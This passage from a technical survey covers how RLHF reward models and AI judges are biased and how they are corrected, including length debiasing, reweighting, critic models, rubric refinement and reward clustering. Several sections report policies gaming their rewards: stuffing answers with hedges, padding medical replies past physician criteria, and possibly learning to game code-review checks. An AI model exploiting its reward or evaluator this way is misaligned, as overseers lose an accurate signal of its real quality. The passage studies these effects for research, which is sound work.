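Another approach is to retrain the reward model on pairs in which length and content vary separately. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) started with 50,000 pairs in which the winner was clearly longer and used GPT-4o-mini to write variants of the responses. Some variants kept the content but changed the length, and others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details. They counted a pair as biased if changing only the length reversed a reward model's preference in more than half of the comparisons. By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased, although the researchers had selected pairs where bias was likely.

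They then built about 412,000 training pairs. In roughly half, the rejected response is a degraded version of the preferred one, with the same length. These pairs resemble a test with planted errors and could teach a reward model to notice smaller differences. The other half contain two different responses, matched in length, with the original preference reversed. These labels are less reliable because they come from a 3-billion-parameter model's judgments after the lengths were matched.

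The retrained reward model also had 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 49% on Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people preferred a much shorter response, and from 49% to 51% on RewardBench. The retraining removed most of the preference for length, but the reward model still did little better than guessing.

Even so, the policy trained on it did better than one trained on the original reward model. Average response length fell from 2,048 to 1,118, and the length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 19% to 37%. The unadjusted win rate rose only from 28% to 33%, so much of the gain comes from the adjustment for length. But short responses alone don't explain the gain, because a policy trained with an alternative correction wrote even shorter ones and had an adjusted win rate of 12%.

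Bharadwaj and colleagues built simpler pairs by taking training pairs in which neither response had a feature such as jargon, having GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and keeping the original winner. Retraining reward models on these pairs reduced their average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, while RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

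In these pairs the rejected response always has the feature, so the data trains the reward model to penalize the feature when it should ignore it. The reward models already favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less, so the retraining overcorrected. Pairs labelled as ties would more directly train the model to ignore the feature.

### Reweighting the existing pairs

Wang and colleagues changed how much each existing training pair counts, which raised hard accuracy on RM-Bench by 14 points. Their method samples many versions of a trained reward model with slightly different parameters. Across these versions, it checks whether the loss on a training pair moves with the loss on a group of benchmark comparisons:

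susceptibility = −covariance( benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss )

A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would raise the benchmark loss. The researchers then specified the change they wanted, which was a higher loss on the easy comparisons, where style helps, and a lower loss on the normal and hard ones. The method solves for the smallest set of weight changes that should produce this. The researchers retrained the reward model with the new weights, swapping the winner and the loser in the 5.3% of pairs whose weights were negative.

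Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on general questions but only from 29.1% to 29.4% on programming. Normal accuracy on programming also stayed near 52%, so the reweighting changed neither the style bias nor the ability to detect bugs there.

The reweighting also lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons for harmless requests from 96% to 52%, so the reward model no longer reliably preferred a full answer to a short refusal. Because each pair has its own weight, the researchers could look for the cause in the weights. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop in accuracy from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on the hard comparisons.

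A second version set separate targets for each kind of prompt. It almost eliminated the fall on harmless requests, but hard accuracy rose by only 10.2 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

The method requires a lot of computation. Computing the susceptibilities for a 9-billion-parameter model took about 2,000 hours of processing on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target requires retraining. The weights can be reused within a model family. They raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they did not train a policy on the corrected reward model.

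### When one bias replaces another

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model and a version that other researchers had retrained to reduce several biases other than those toward formatting. The retrained version preferred bold text 77.5% of the time, down from 95.5%, but preferred lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they looked for it in full training runs. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B on the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, minus a length penalty:

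reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

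The rise in confidence is easy to explain because hedging lowers both parts of the reward. A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.72 points when λ is 8, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models also give hedged answers lower scores. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, though shorter answers may leave out reasoning that had helped the model reach the right answer. If the confidence and accuracy figures cover comparable questions, the gap between them grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 points come from lower accuracy. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the penalty did harm, but weaker evidence that training shifted from making answers longer to making them more confident.

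It also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A larger policy may be able to answer factual questions correctly in fewer words. The reward model was an odd choice for a length penalty because its series was already unusually resistant to length bias. A penalty that offsets a real bias may do less damage. In the DPO runs by Huang and colleagues, the penalty improved benchmark results compared with uncorrected training. But most of those benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where Lamparth and colleagues also found no loss, and none measures confidence.

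### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained with it to one trained without it.

| True quality | Other style features stay the same | Another style feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

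A further category covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data that developers use to fit them, such as human labels or AI labels.

The researchers prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even for someone who knows the true quality of every response. The proof uses the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty. Suppose the evaluator's score is the sum of true quality, length and confidence. Each varies among the original policy's responses along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and quality and confidence are uncorrelated. Removing length from the score then has these effects:

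change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

With β at 1, the same correction can produce four different outcomes.

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
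| +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the original policy. The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so the test scores are the same.

The correlations in this table differ slightly from those in the paper. The paper counts any change in another style feature as substitution, even a decrease. In the published proof, the second feature is positively correlated with length, so both fall in the cases labelled as substitution. A negative correlation fits hedging better, since hedged answers are longer and less confident, and the proof still holds.

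Test sets are still useful despite the theorem. A developer who builds one from the policy's own responses can estimate these correlations before training, and can forecast the outcome by weighting each response by exp(score / β). The forecast becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the original policy rarely produces.

A second theorem is that measuring quality and the other style features in both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but few developers take these measurements. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported all the evidence needed to establish success. Five showed a fall in true quality in at least one setting. Two of these falls appeared only when the researchers retested the calibration method and the correction by Fein and colleagues, though the correction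 by Fein and colleagues still improved quality with four of five reward models. Another 12 reported better policies but did not track enough other features, and the remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the resulting policy's confidence.

### Checks for a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

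1. Train a policy briefly with and without the correction, or have each version of the evaluator pick the best of several responses. Measure true quality with a judge that doesn't share the training reward's criteria.
2. Report changes in at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.
4. Measure any remaining preference for length among responses to the same prompt.
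5. Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, although all the rankings stay the same.
6. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, it probably removed useful information.

Of these tests, having the evaluator pick the best of several responses takes the least compute because it requires no training. Like any test on the current policy's responses, it can miss habits that the policy develops later.

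Passing every check rules out substitution only among the features the developer measured. The developer can look for others by comparing word and formatting counts in the two policies' responses.

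## Helping evaluators see finer differences

Correcting an evaluator's style bias rarely helps it detect more errors. For it to distinguish smaller differences, a developer has to help it find the errors it misses or change how it turns what it finds into a score.

### AI critics for human raters

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and lists problems with the answer. Researchers hope raters can check a stated flaw more easily than they can find one on their own.

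In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and labelers wrote every criticism of it they could think of. In half of the reviews, they also saw eight criticisms from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The people who wrote some of the summaries had deliberately included a well-hidden flaw and recorded what it was. Labelers found 27% of these flaws without the model's criticisms and 45% with them, in about the same time.

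The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 73% of the criticisms written without help valid, and 71% of those written with help. But labelers with help wrote more criticisms, so by these figures the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Help also lowered the average rating labelers gave the model's own summaries, from 5.6 out of 7 to 4.9.

Saunders and colleagues found that their critic models could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to write a criticism that explained why. They saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

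*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) studies code review. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as a reviewer would. They were supposed to keep only bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the same program, which was easier because they knew what a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

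CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. These bugs were probably easier to catch than average, because a rater had already caught each of them.

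CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique and edited it were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer bugs, though still more than contractors working without it. Critiques that make more claims catch more real bugs and contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

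reward model score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus increases both the number of real bugs found and the number invented. The best bonus size for training a policy is unknown, because finding it would take a separate training run for each size.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for 6% of the answers rated flawless. The difference arises partly because CriticGPT picked out suspicious answers and partly because raters who saw a critique knew where to look. Some raters may also have believed problems that CriticGPT invented. About three quarters of the reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so raters had many unproductive reports to check.

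### What happens when the help is wrong

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on items the model got wrong. Showing raters two outputs with contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce the problem.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the effect of showing people a model's top two answers on 122 items where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model got right. On the items it got wrong, where a developer most needs human judgment, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance.

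Both studies showed people a model's answers or verdicts. A critique may be safer because it points to a passage the rater can check, but only if the rater checks it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-generated labels for tables of emissions data. Participants with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of its errors. More than half of all participants skipped the attitude survey, so this is only weak evidence for choosing sceptical raters.

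Some critics invent flaws much more often than others. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI systems that review scientific papers and found that one invented about 3.6% of the flaws it reported, while another invented 16.2%. All of the invented flaws were minor, which limits the damage if raters give more weight to serious flaws.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI now uses an AI reviewer to check every proposed change to its internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer works much better when it can read the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines. *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (ZenML, 2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, adds that the company tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms even if it misses more bugs, and that developers changed their code after 52.7% of its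 comments.

None of these figures gives the share of bugs that the reviewer misses. The same Codex model both writes and reviews code, so it probably has some of the same blind spots in both roles. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

### Where finer discrimination matters most

Few developers can afford a critic or an expert for every comparison. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators most need to be accurate about the best responses.

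Their main theorem measures true quality, q, by a response's rank among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The evaluator gives each response a score u = f(q), and the function f may put responses in the wrong order. The scores must be spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the true qualities are. If training reaches the best possible policy under a KL penalty, then

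average quality = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / ( β (exp(1/β) − 1) )

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the response that scores u, and exp(u/β) determines how often the trained policy produces it. Average quality is also the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy. The KL divergence depends only on β, so we can use the formula to compare good and bad evaluators at the same distance from the starting policy.

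The exponential makes high scores count far more than low ones. With β at 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth of scores, and fewer than one in 10,000 come from the bottom tenth.

Zhang and colleagues simulated evaluators that rank some of the responses in exactly the reverse order. The formula gives these win rates, with stronger training toward the bottom of the table:

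| β | All ranked correctly | Top tenth reversed | Top half reversed | Bottom nine tenths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% | 56% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 80% | 63% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 89% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 92% | 52% | 97% |

When an evaluator reverses the order of the top half, the win rate rises at first and then falls back toward 50%, much as in overoptimization. An evaluator that orders only the top tenth correctly does badly under light training but almost perfectly under strong training. Reversing only the bottom half never lowers the win rate by more than about 2 points.

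The damage also depends on how much of the top of the ranking is wrong. When the top tenth is reversed, the win rate peaks at about 93% and then declines only slightly, toward 90%. But ranks don't show how much better one response is than another. The difference between the 90th and 99th percentiles could be as small as a slightly clearer sentence or as serious as a missed diagnosis.

The theorem's assumptions exclude many of the errors real evaluators make. It assumes that scores depend only on true quality, so equally good responses always score the same and style has no effect. It also assumes that scores are evenly distributed, which rules out the ties that a hard threshold produces. If an evaluator gave the whole top tenth of responses one score, strong training would bring the win rate to about 95%, because the policy would sample among those responses as it did before training. Style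 bias could be more harmful, since the best responses often differ so little in quality that style can decide their order.

### Writing rubrics from very good responses

The best responses are hard to study because the policy rarely writes them. A developer can get them from stronger models, but a reward model trained on their responses may learn the stronger models' style instead of what makes the responses good. A rubric limits the score to named criteria, but two strong answers often meet all of them and tie.

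Zhang and colleagues refine the rubric until it separates strong answers that would otherwise tie. GPT-4.1 writes a first version from the prompt alone. The rubric then scores a pool of responses from stronger models, and GPT-4.1 compares the top two and turns their differences into new or sharper criteria. The scoring and comparison repeat with the new rubric. For one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

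The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO on each kind of rubric, using GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. GPT-4.1 then compared the resulting models with Qwen3-8B, a version of the same base model that its developer had trained to follow instructions and reason.

| Basis for the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, medical | Win rate, finance | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
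| Prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a good model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| One pair from a better model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from the better model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates measure how well each rubric conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences. The researchers chose this design to keep disagreements between two judges from affecting the comparison, but it can't show whether those preferences are right. HealthBench is a better test because physicians wrote its criteria, and the gain there was smaller but clear.

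Some of the benefit may also come from the stronger models' knowledge. Fine-tuning the base model on the better model's answers gave win rates of 35.9% on general prompts and 25.8% on medical ones, higher than those from training with the unrefined rubric. Training with the most refined rubrics gave even higher win rates.

Refinement helped most on pairs of responses from the stronger Qwen3-8B, as the theorem predicts. On these pairs, the rubric's agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% to 49.2% after refinement with four pairs from the better model. On pairs from the weaker base model, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean worse than guessing. Refined rubrics still missed or tied about half of the close comparisons. In longer training runs, they delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it.

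### Judges that must give the right reasons

An AI judge can pick the right response for a bad reason, such as the response's length. This does no harm at first, but the judge will fail once the policy learns to write long wrong answers. Two methods from 2026 therefore train the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts.

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the judge first list how two responses differ. It labels each difference as material (such as a wrong fact) or immaterial (such as length), turns the material ones into a short rubric, applies the rubric to both responses, and then picks a winner. A larger model produced the training examples, writing each rubric from the list of differences without seeing the responses. This made it harder for the model to invent criteria to justify a winner it had already chosen.

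In reinforcement learning, the judge's reward is

reward = verdict correct (1 or 0) × match between its reasons and the reference reasons

Scoring counts at most as many of the judge's claims as there are reference reasons, and each claim can match only one reason. Without the limit on claims, the judge learned to list 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes STEP-GRM, a method for training a judge model that compares responses. The judge writes its own criteria, decides which response is better on each or declares a tie, and then gives an overall verdict. During training, a second model checks the verdict on each criterion. It is shown one criterion at a time and isn't shown the overall verdict, so the judge gets a lower reward if it awards every criterion to the response it chose overall.

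Both papers report results on comparisons from a dataset called HelpSteer3.

| Training | RightDiff: verdicts correct | RightDiff: correct for the wrong reasons | STEP-GRM: verdicts correct | STEP-GRM: criteria judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 74.5% | 10.8% | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 75.1% | 22.5% | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Full method | 77.7% | 4.6% | 76.7% | 65.8% |

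In both experiments, rewarding only the verdict made verdicts slightly more accurate but the reasons worse, which a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed. The two results are not fully independent, since the papers share a first author and the experiments share most of their training data. Other AI models derived the reference reasons from human feedback, so a "wrong" reason is one that doesn't match those references.

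These judges gave better reasons but were not especially good at finding errors. A judge can correctly treat bugs as important and formatting as unimportant, yet still miss a bug. RightDiff averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench and STEP-GRM 75.7%, well below the 92.8% of the Skywork-Reward-V2 model of similar size. On the benchmark's programming tasks, the two judges scored only 63% and 64%. The commercial judges they outperformed date from 2024.

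Some judges write out a full comparison before each verdict. Policies trained with DPO on their verdicts had length-adjusted win rates of 42.5% and 42.1%, compared with 41.5% when the verdicts came from an older Skywork reward model. That is a small improvement given the extra text these judges have to generate.

### When minor criteria outweigh a critical one

A rubric can list the right criteria and still favour the wrong response, because the score is usually a weighted sum. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives a weight of 3 to telling the user to call an ambulance and a weight of 1 to each of six minor criteria. A response that meets all the minor criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 6/9, while one that tells the user to call an ambulance and meets two minor criteria scores 5/9.

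In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on such rubric sums with medical prompts raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether a response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the response not bury the referral in verbose text.

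The researchers could see the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. A developer can run the same test on any rubric.

One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets all of them:

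reward = total weight of the groups fully met / total weight of all groups

In the chest pain example, the ambulance criterion could be grouped with the two minor criteria that the second response meets, and the other four criteria could form another group. The first response would then score 4/9 and the second 5/9, so the better response scores higher. However, a response that meets the ambulance criterion but only one of those two minor criteria would get no credit for that group.

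ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, uses a language model to rewrite each rubric as two to five such groups. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care.

| Training reward | Physician criteria | Detailed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
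| Weighted sum, responses limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss, while shorter responses recovered almost none. The weighted sum therefore caused part of the damage, in addition to any caused by faults the rubrics omit. In medicine, having the judge read the whole list of criteria and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, without any need to rewrite the criteria. In science, that method and simple grouping each recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

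No version brought the physician score back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so extra material can raise the reward. Responses from the model trained with it averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Putting everything in a single group removes the incentive to add material but makes the reward very coarse. When the researchers tried it, in about two thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compares, every response got the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from those sets.

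### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues tested in their medical and science runs, keeps the weighted sum but leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same reduced rubric. When a generic criterion is left out, a habit that satisfies it, such as opening with a tidy summary, adds no reward for that criterion.

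Dropout adds noise to the reward but doesn't change which responses score higher on average. The noise is greatest when a response's lead depends on one criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion of weight 4 and the other through four criteria of weight 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established explanation.

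Dropping half of the criteria raised the held-out judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores rose less, from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science, so a developer who already stops training near the peak would gain little. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Each setting had only one run.

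Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best in medicine, and dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses was even worse, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the held-out judge's scores in both subjects.

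### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Main cost | Errors it helps with | New errors it can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critic for raters | A critique per answer, and time to check it | Flaws that raters overlook | Invented flaws, and trust in a mistaken critic |
| Rubrics refined on strong responses | Strong responses and several model calls per prompt, once | Differences between good answers | The rubric writer's own preferences |
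| Judges trained on reasons | Annotated training data, and a longer output per verdict | Verdicts based on length or formatting | Mistakes in the reference reasons |
| Joint criteria | One rewrite per rubric | Critical omissions that minor points offset | No credit for partial progress, and more ties |
| Rubric dropout | Almost none | Habits that exploit a single criterion | Noisier rewards |

Which fix will help depends on where the evaluation loses information about quality. A developer can check how the verifier judged a response with a known serious error on the relevant criterion. If the verifier marked the criterion as failed but the response still won, the fault is in how the rubric combines its criteria, and a better judge won't help. If the verifier marked the criterion as met, the developer needs a stronger verifier or tools for checking. If the rubric has no relevant criterion,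 comparing very good responses may supply one.

A critic is the most direct help for human raters, but its benefit depends on how they treat its mistakes. A developer can measure this by repeating the planted-error test with critiques attached, including invented criticisms of some sound answers. If raters catch 45% of the planted errors instead of 27% but also reject many more sound answers, the critic may have made them stricter without making them better at telling sound answers from flawed ones. The developer can check this by comparing d′ with and without the critiques.

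## Rewarding only the differences an evaluator can see

If a developer can't make an evaluator more discerning, they can stop rewarding the differences it judges unreliably. Responses then get the same reward when the difference between their scores is too small to trust, so the policy can't increase its reward by replacing one with another.

### Grouping scores into clusters

Viswanathan and colleagues call their version of this remedy reward clustering. It uses the scores of an existing reward model and needs no retraining. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and the method then takes four steps:

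1. Score each response several times with dropout, which switches off a small random part of the network on each pass. The researchers used four passes with 2% dropout. The spread of these scores gives each response a standard deviation, σ.
2. For each pair of responses, calculate the probability that their scores are equivalent, meaning that they differ by less than a margin, Δ:

   P(equivalent) = Φ( (Δ − gap) / s ) − Φ( (−Δ − gap) / s ), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

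3. Merge responses into groups, starting with the most similar, as long as every pair within a group has a probability of equivalence above a cutoff, p*.
4. Rank the groups by average score, and give every response in a group the same whole-number reward.

The scores below are invented. Every σ is 0.5, Δ is 2 and p* is 80%. The last two columns show the advantages GRPO would compute.

| Response | Raw score | Clustered reward | Advantage, raw | Advantage, clustered |
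|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 3 | +1.14 | +1.60 |
| B | 6.1 | 2 | +0.77 | +0.27 |
| C | 5.4 | 2 | +0.49 | +0.27 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | −1.09 | −1.07 |
| E | 1.0 | 1 | −1.30 | −1.07 |

D and E have a 98% probability of being equivalent, and B and C have a 97% probability, so each pair forms a group. The probability is 94% for A and B but only 71% for A and C, so A forms its own group. Training no longer favours B over C or D over E. However, A's lead over B grows from about 0.4 to 1.3, even though the method gives them a 94% probability of being equivalent. As with Luce's coffee cups, a boundary sometimes has to separate close neighbours, and whole-number rewards then exaggerate the gap between them.

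The margin, Δ, has to suit the reward model's scale. Viswanathan and colleagues used a Δ of 10 for two Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM, and chose these values with only 13 handwritten prompts. If dropout noise is small, a Δ of 10 would put two of the Wimbledon champions, Djokovic (−1.3) and Hsieh (−8.2), in one group. But clustering can't remove an unjustified gap larger than the margin, so Farah (−19.3), another champion, would fall into a lower group with Sock (−18.8), who won nothing.

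Varying the number of dropout passes from 3 to 12 made almost no difference, so the choice of Δ probably matters more than a precise estimate of σ. Clustering lengthened GRPO training by about 15%, as throughput fell from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute.

### What clustering does to the rankings

On the RewardBench 2 questions with several acceptable answers, clustering raised specificity (the share of pairs of equally good responses treated as equal) for all four reward models. It also lowered discriminative ability, the share of unequal pairs in which the better response clearly wins.

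| Reward model | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% | 52.5% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% | 50.4% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| GRM | 41.4% | 78.5% | 97.0% | 82.6% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% | 56.0% | 93.3% | 85.4% |

The average of the two measures rose in every case. But the gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper lists its clustered specificity as 43.6% at the default number of passes, barely above the raw figure.

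The downside looks larger on a stricter measure. The share of prompts on which every correct answer outscored every wrong one fell from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. A single tie between a right and a wrong answer is enough to fail a prompt, but such a tie also lets the policy give that wrong answer without losing any reward.

Suppose responses are either right or wrong, and the raw scores correctly rank 94% of pairs with one right and one wrong response, and reverse the other 6%. Under the researchers' theory for bell-shaped errors, rounding every score to right or wrong at the best cutoff leaves 75% of these pairs in the correct order, ties 23% and reverses 2%. It also ties 77% of the pairs whose responses are both right or both wrong, none of which were tied before. Rounding therefore removes most of the reversed rankings and most of the false differences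 between equal responses, but it also loses about a fifth of the correct rankings.

### Policies trained on clustered rewards

To test whether clustering reduces exploitation, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on data with a planted preference for hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In 80% or 90% of the pairs of responses, one followed precise instructions correctly and the other didn't. In the rest, both were equally correct, but only the preferred one hedged.

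Policies trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then worse. When hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, these policies filled their answers with hedges at the expense of the task. One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. After 112 training steps, the policy trained on raw scores inserted "possibly" throughout its answer. The policy trained on clustered rewards gave the same answer, "I am a Casino", at steps 64 and 112.

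A simpler correction, clipping extreme scores, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%. The planted preference was always the minority signal, which favors clustering. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a style preference affects the score more than correctness does.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them from mathematics and instruction-following datasets and half from real chatbot conversations. They used four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks, which makes 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards, with three runs per setting. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as ties. These are the average scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the untrained model scores 47.2:

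| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Clustering helped most where training on raw scores had made the policy worse than the untrained model. In those cases, it recovered most of the loss but did not improve on the untrained model. It made little difference with Skywork V1, the best reward model tested.

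The drop from 51.6 to 33.4 came from one run in which the policy answered the example problems in its prompt instead of the question. The same failure occurred with raw rewards. The researchers report no significant regressions, but only because that one failure made the standard deviation 28 points. Three runs are too few to tell whether clustering makes such failures rarer. All the policies started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and were trained with GRPO.

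*Echo-N1* (2025) gives some independent support from training for empathetic dialogue. Its reward models estimate the probability that a response is better than a reference answer. With one of them, using only whether the response was better or worse as the reward gave better results than using the probability, and reward hacking started later.

### Why a reward has to vary

Coarser rewards can also slow learning, because a policy learns nothing from responses that all get the same reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's responses to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise quality by a set amount is at least proportional to

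(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

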